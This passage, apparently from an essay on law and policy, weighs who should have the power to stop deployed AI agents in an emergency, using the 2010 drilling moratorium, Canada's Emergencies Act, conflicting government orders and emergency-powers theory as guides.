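A regulator doesn't always need to halt everything. Perez cites the US road safety regulator's recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road.

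### The 2010 drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. On 28 May, with the well still leaking, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services and other companies that served the rigs sued.

Schiff (2010) explains in *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster* that the department had the power to suspend drilling that created an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm. The companies argued that the department had not shown such a risk at every rig. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed and blocked the ban in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). According to Perez, Feldman called the ban a "blanket moratorium, with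 no parameters".

In the environmental group Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, its lawyer David Guest objected that after a jetliner crashed, the government could reasonably ground the whole fleet until it knew the cause.

The comparison works only if the rigs have as much in common as the aircraft do. In 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, and every 787 had the same kind of battery. Deepwater rigs differ in design, age and crew, but they may share a weakness outside the rig. For instance, with so many ships and so much equipment already committed to one spill, it might be impossible to contain another. That danger exists however safe any particular rig is, and it is a better argument for a general ban than the explosion alone.

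The injunction changed very little, because on 12 July the department withdrew its order and issued another much like it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit then declined to decide whether Feldman had been right, because the order he had blocked no longer existed. In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt, finding that its conduct showed "defiance", according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). The appeals court reversed that finding by two votes to one, as Winston & Strawn's *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision* (2013) reports. Feldman's injunction had covered only the original moratorium, so the second one did not violate it.

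A judge who blocks a stop should therefore specify what evidence or narrower scope would make a new one lawful. Otherwise, the government can issue a similar order and the companies have to start their challenge again. Delay did economic harm in this case. Perez cites an estimate that the moratorium eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, although its effects must be hard to separate from those of the spill.

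If officials halted every AI agent in the country because one had emptied a bank account, they would make the mistake Feldman identified. They could more easily defend halting every agent that ran the same model version or depended on the same broken fraud check.

### Three places to put the power

The power to stop agents could be an ordinary power of the companies that run them, a standing power of an industry regulator, or a power that exists only in a declared national emergency. These options can be combined, and each suits a different problem.

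| Problem | Company's ordinary power | Regulator's standing power | Declared national emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's faulty agent | Best choice | Useful if the company refuses | Too slow, and probably unlawful |
| A fault spreading across many companies | Each company sees too little | Best choice | Possible if the damage is severe enough |
| An agent that hospitals depend on | Hospitals can stop their own use | Can arrange an orderly stop | Mainly useful for keeping patients safe afterwards |

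A wholesaler whose payment agent malfunctions knows what its agents are for and can halt them in a minute, while a regulator would first have to learn that the agents existed. Canadian law would not allow the government to declare a national emergency over one company's faulty payment agent, because ordinary law can deal with it.

A declaration also takes time. The Canadian prime minister convened his crisis group on 10 February 2022, and the declaration came four days later.

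A regulator that sees reports from many companies can have good reason to stop their agents even when no single company does. Suppose a flaw in a widely used model makes payment agents slightly more likely to pay the wrong account. A company that thinks there is a 1% chance of such a flaw sees one odd payment, which is twice as likely if the flaw exists. The chance rises to only about 2%, below the wholesaler's 7.7% threshold, so the company reasonably carries on. But if a regulator supervises five such companies and all five report an odd payment, the chance is about 24%, assuming the payments are independent evidence. That is above the threshold, so the regulator should order a stop.

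The same model may run payment agents at a bank, booking agents at a clinic and dispatch agents at a trucking firm. Three regulators would each see a few odd events. If all three could order a shutdown but none was in charge, each might wait for the others. Korea's emergency shutdown has this weakness. One agency should collect the reports and have the power to order a shutdown, after consulting the others if there is time.

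A government might also declare a national emergency, but Canada's Emergencies Act fits this problem badly. A software fault has no political aim, so it is hard to class as the threat to national security that a public order emergency requires. The appeal court also refused to treat economic damage alone as serious violence. An accident that caused a breakdown in essential services could count as a public welfare emergency, but the act expressly allows the government to prohibit the use of specified property only in a public order emergency. The public welfare powers cover the "requisition, use or disposition" of property. It is unclear whether that includes switching off an agent that its owner wants to keep running.

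Suppose an agent processes medication orders for 40 hospitals, and there is a 30% chance that a fault is harming one patient an hour. Checking for the fault would take ten hours, and leaving the agent running until then would harm three patients on average. Stopping it abruptly would lose orders and harm four. Moving the hospitals to paper over two hours and then stopping the agent would harm 0.6 patients on average during the move, and perhaps one more through mistakes on paper. This orderly stop would harm the fewest patients.

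The company that sells the agent is badly placed to organise hospitals' switch to paper, because it doesn't know which wards have enough staff to work that way. A health regulator could set the order in which hospitals switch over and make each confirm that it was ready. If the stop left hospitals unable to cope, declaring an emergency would be useful. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, the government could direct qualified people to provide essential services, with reasonable compensation, and set up emergency hospitals.

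Companies should therefore act first, and a regulator should be able to act if they can't or won't. General emergency powers should mostly be for dealing with the consequences. The main objection is that a regulator's standing power attracts less attention than a declaration of a national emergency and may become routine. That risk is real, so the power needs a short time limit and an early court hearing. On the other hand, a standing power would make it harder to justify declaring a national emergency, at least in Canada, where the government must show that no other law is enough.

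### When one authority says stop and another says continue

An American power station faced conflicting government demands in 2005. Virginia's environmental officials demanded that the coal-fired plant on the Potomac River deal with its air pollution, and its owner shut it down in August. But the city of Washington needed the plant as a backup, so in December the US Department of Energy ordered it to run. Virginia later fined the owner over emissions produced while it was following the federal order.

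Since Congress changed the law in 2015, a company that obeys an emergency order to generate electricity no longer violates environmental law by doing so. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days unless the department renews it, and it must keep the environmental harm as small as practicable.

The hospitals' agent could cause a similar conflict. A cybersecurity agency might order the vendor to halt the agent because an intruder has taken control of it, while a health department orders the vendor to keep it available. The vendor cannot obey both orders, and it shouldn't have to choose between them by guessing which would bring the larger fine if ignored.

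The conflict is often less serious than it looks. The health department wants patients to get the right drugs, whether an agent or a pharmacist processes the orders. If hospitals keep a minimum service that works without AI, as Perez recommends, the agent can stop while the service continues. The department should therefore order hospitals to maintain the service and let them choose how.

If the hospitals have no substitute, the law could name one official to choose between the two orders within an hour. Until then, the stop order could take priority unless the other authority identifies a specific danger to life. Whichever order prevails, the company should be immune from penalties for disobeying the other.

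When the two authorities belong to different countries, no official can settle a conflict between their orders. If an American agency orders a vendor to halt an agent and a French hospital authority orders it to continue, the vendor will probably obey whichever government can do it more harm. The two governments could agree on a procedure beforehand, but until they do, the hospital should plan on losing the agent without notice.

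### Using the power for something else

In October 2008 the British government froze the UK assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act. Nobody accused the bank of terrorism, but the order had a legal basis because the act also allowed freezes to prevent harm to the British economy. Few people would have expected an anti-terrorism law to include that power.

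A power to stop agents could drift in the same way. An order telling payment gateways to refuse requests from the agents of named people would closely resemble the 2022 order telling Canadian banks to freeze protesters' accounts. Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys were affected by the Canadian order and challenged it in court, according to Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal*. As more people use agents to pay bills and book travel, switching off someone's agents may become almost as serious as freezing their account.

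Lawfare reports Jeffery Tobin's argument that governments across the Americas, including those of Ecuador, Honduras and the United States, increasingly use emergency measures as ordinary tools. It treats the Canadian ruling as a notable exception.

The best protection is to require stop orders to identify agents by what they are doing, not by who owns them. An order could cover "agents that send payments to these forged accounts" but not "agents belonging to this organisation's donors". Some emergency laws also forbid particular uses of their powers. Canada's government may not use its public welfare powers to end a strike, and Britain's emergency regulations may not prohibit one. A law on agents could similarly forbid stops aimed at protest, journalism or industrial action.

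Such a ban should depend on the purpose of the order rather than on where the agent runs, since otherwise a criminal could protect a dangerous agent by running it from a newspaper's office. Purpose is hard to judge, especially if the order is secret, so officials should have to publish their reasons within a few days, leaving out only the technical details that would help an attacker.

### Can law control emergency powers?

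Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposes making emergency powers steadily harder to prolong. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he would let the executive act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of the legislature could continue the emergency for about two months. Further extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. Canada's House of Commons approved the use of the Emergencies Act in 2022 by 185 votes to 151, or 55%, which would have been enough for the two-month period but not for an extension.

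The scheme addresses the American problem of emergencies that last for decades. One objection is that just over a fifth of legislators could eventually end a response to a danger that was still real. A more serious objection is that frightened legislators tend to vote together. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised military force with only one dissenting vote across both houses. Ackerman's thresholds would not have restrained anyone that week, but they might have a year or two later.

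Agent stops would rarely last long enough for repeated votes, but a regulator could apply the same principle by requiring stronger evidence for each renewal. A 30% chance of danger might justify the first ten days of a stop, but after months of investigation officials should be able to show a higher probability.

Oren Gross doubts that law can anticipate every emergency. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that in an extreme case, officials may have to break the law to protect the public. They should then admit it openly, and the public should decide whether to approve what they did or punish them. He thinks this is safer than stretching the law to cover the emergency, because the law stays stretched afterwards. The wholesaler's clerk would be following Gross's advice by halting the payments without permission, telling everyone immediately and accepting the consequences.

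But officials have strong reasons to hide what they did or to claim that it was lawful. After losing in court over the drilling moratorium, the Interior Department issued a new order under the same statute and defended it as legal. Relying on public approval also does little to protect unpopular people, such as the protesters whose accounts the Canadian government froze. Gross's approach may be unavoidable when nobody has foreseen the problem, but it doesn't justify leaving the law on stopping agents unwritten, because the need to stop them is already foreseeable.

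Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule take the opposite view from Ackerman. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency, because the executive has more information and can act faster, and because judges are not good at telling necessary measures from unnecessary ones. They also argue that politics restrains the executive better than law does.

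The Canadian case gives some support to those who favor judicial deference to the executive. A judge-led inquiry looked at similar evidence to two courts and reached the opposite conclusion, so it is hard to be confident that judicial review leads to the right answer. But deference makes most sense if the executive uses its better information. The Canadian cabinet had advice from its own intelligence service that undercut its case, and it acted without getting a second assessment. Political restraint would also do little for a small company that officials had shut down by mistake, because few voters would ever hear of it.

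Posner and Vermeule are right that a judge should rarely overrule an order to stop an agent in its first hours, when any delay could be disastrous and the evidence is still coming in. That argument weakens with each day. By the second week, there has been enough time for officials to put their evidence in writing and for a judge to read it.
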